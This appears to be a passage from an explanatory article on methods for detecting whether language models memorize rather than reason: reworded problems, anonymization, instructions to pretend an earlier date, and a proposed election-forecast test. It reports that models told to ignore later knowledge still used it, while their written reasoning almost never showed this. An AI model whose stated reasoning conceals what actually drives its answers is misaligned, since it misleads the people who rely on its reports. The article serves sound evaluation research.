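The researchers also reworded the problems without changing the answers. When the models answered without writing out their working, they failed 14% to 30% of the reworded English problems, even though they had solved all the originals. Rewording alone can therefore cause a large drop in accuracy, but some of this drop is probably chance, since the researchers had selected problems that the models got right the first time. A drop is evidence of memorized answers only if it is larger than the one rewording causes.

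A model that writes out its working may solve both an original problem and an altered version, so its scores can hide the fact that it has memorized the original. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, therefore make models answer immediately. They compare results on the original problems with results on altered versions that need the same steps and use numbers of similar size. A model may do some of the calculation without writing it down, but that should help equally with both versions. If it does much better on the originals, it has probably memorized them.

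### What a model loses with the names

Anonymizing a question keeps most of the evidence and makes it harder for the model to connect that evidence to a stored outcome, but the names and numbers it removes may be evidence too. For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs is probably bad news from a failing retailer, but may be good news from a profitable technology company that is cutting costs. If both announcements become "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", a model can't tell them apart.

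*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of how much information anonymization removes. GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would lower each company's credit rating within a year. All the calls took place after the model's October 2023 cutoff, so it could not have memorized the outcomes.

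The researchers compared the original transcripts with two anonymized versions. One replaced names, numbers and dates with labels. For the other, a language model hid identifying details and reworded the text if it could still recognize the company or date. With the originals, the chance of a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the model's estimate. The difference was 4.7 points with labels and 4.9 with the more thorough method. The anonymized estimates added no detectable information to those from the originals.

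A drop in performance after anonymization therefore does not measure recall. A better test is whether the names help more before the cutoff than after it. Wu and colleagues' results imply that the original text outperformed simple labels by about 1.8 points before the cutoff and 1.4 after it, and chance could easily explain the gap between those two figures. In this case, anonymization removed useful information but little or no recall. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a larger one might remember more downgrades.

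Names can also make a model's answers worse. Glasserman and Lin found that GPT-3.5 judged headlines about large companies better without the names. But hiding a name sometimes makes a question impossible to answer. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and the model could no longer work out the answer.

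Anonymization may also fail to hide the company or event. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 66.9% of Wu and colleagues' transcripts with simple labels, compared with 9.0% after the more thorough method. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) notes that market value and industry are enough to identify most of the largest companies. Famous elections are similarly hard to disguise, because a figure such as 150 million voters fits very few countries. Anonymization is therefore most likely to fail for the events that a model remembers best.

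Researchers can test a disguise by asking models to identify the original. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces names and moves all the dates in an event by the same random amount, which preserves the time between them. Three models then try to identify the event. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten models try to identify stocks from disguised market data. The best model includes the right stock among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time.

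### Telling a model to forget

The easiest method is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with about 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, of which 201 were settled before every model's cutoff and about 275 after every model's cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If this worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

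Without the instruction, the models did far better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores, leaving a gap of 0.064 for six ordinary models and 0.086 for three trained to reason at length. Almost 99% of the reasoning models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

The earlier questions were not much easier for people. In the first two weeks after each question opened, human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a later cutoff, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

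Still, the 52% may overstate how badly the instruction failed. A model that obeyed it would be forecasting 2025 from the start of 2023, which is harder than forecasting 2023. The human scores don't account for this, because people made their forecasts soon after each question opened.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress, but they did not measure coverage, and the subjects differ in other ways. Counting the articles about each event would test their explanation.

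A model can also appear to follow an instruction to ignore later information because it never learned the outcome. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by first testing the model without any restriction and keeping only the stock prices and event dates it recalls. In the restricted tests, models often used later information anyway, especially when the pretended date was close to the event.

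### A sequence for testing election forecasts

A researcher who wants to know whether a model predicts elections or remembers them could combine these methods as follows:

1. Draw elections with two main candidates at random from a complete list, and count the coverage of each result over the same number of days. Do this before the model answers anything, so that its scores can't influence the choice of measure.
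2. Match heavily covered elections with lightly covered ones that had equally large poll leads and similar polls. A rule that always picks the poll leader should do about equally well in both groups, before and after the cutoff.
3. Turn off web search and give the model the poll and the same kinds of background facts for every election. Score the elections before and after the cutoff separately, leaving out those close to it. Check in advance that enough elections remain to detect a realistic change in slope.
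4. Run a recall probe in a new session. Include elections after the cutoff, where the model's accuracy shows how often it guesses correctly.
5. Repeat the forecasts with the two candidates' poll figures swapped, and again with names hidden and dates shifted.

Swapping the polls can reveal recall without relying on a drop in accuracy. Let *r* be the share of results that the model recalls and *a* the share of elections that the poll leader wins. If the model follows the poll whenever it doesn't recall the result, it names the real winner this often:

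- with the real poll: *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*
- with the swapped poll: *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

These add up to 1 + *r*, so subtracting 1 from the sum gives the share recalled, however reliable the polls are. Suppose again that poll leaders win 70% of elections, and that the model recalls 60% of presidential results and 5% of mayoral ones. For presidential races, it names the real winner 88% of the time with real polls and 72% of the time with swapped ones. The share recalled is then 88% + 72% − 100% = 60%. For mayoral races, the figures are 71.5% and 33.5%, which gives 5%.

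A model may also still pick the real winner because it knows which party usually wins there, or because the swapped poll looks implausible. Repeating the calculation for elections after the cutoff measures these influences. Let *k* be that result and *q* the result for earlier elections. If the influences are equally strong in both periods, the share recalled is (*q* − *k*)/(1 − *k*). For example, if *q* is 64% and *k* is 10%, the share is 60%.

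The researcher can then read the results together:

| Results | What they support |
|---|---|
| The slope flattens after the cutoff, and the model sticks with the real winners of famous earlier elections when the polls are swapped | Recall that increases with coverage |
| There is little slope before the cutoff, but the recall probe is usually right and the model sticks with the real winners in both groups | Recall of nearly all the older results |
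| The slope is similar on both sides of the cutoff, and the model's answers follow the swapped polls | Reasoning from the polls, perhaps with help from background knowledge |
| The recall probe is often right, but the model's answers follow the swapped polls | Stored results that the model mostly doesn't use in its forecasts |
| Names improve accuracy more before the cutoff than after it | Recall, if the names are equally informative in both periods |
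| Hiding names lowers accuracy equally before and after the cutoff | Neither, because the names may simply be useful evidence |
| The slope flattens, but the recall probe and swapped polls show no sign of recall | Neither, because chance or a change in difficulty could explain it |
| The estimates are too imprecise to tell a flat slope from a steep one | Neither |

If a model's answer changes to match the swapped polls, this shows only that the model uses the evidence it receives. It could do this by always naming the candidate who is ahead in the polls. To show that it weighs the evidence well, it would have to beat that rule on elections held after its training cutoff.
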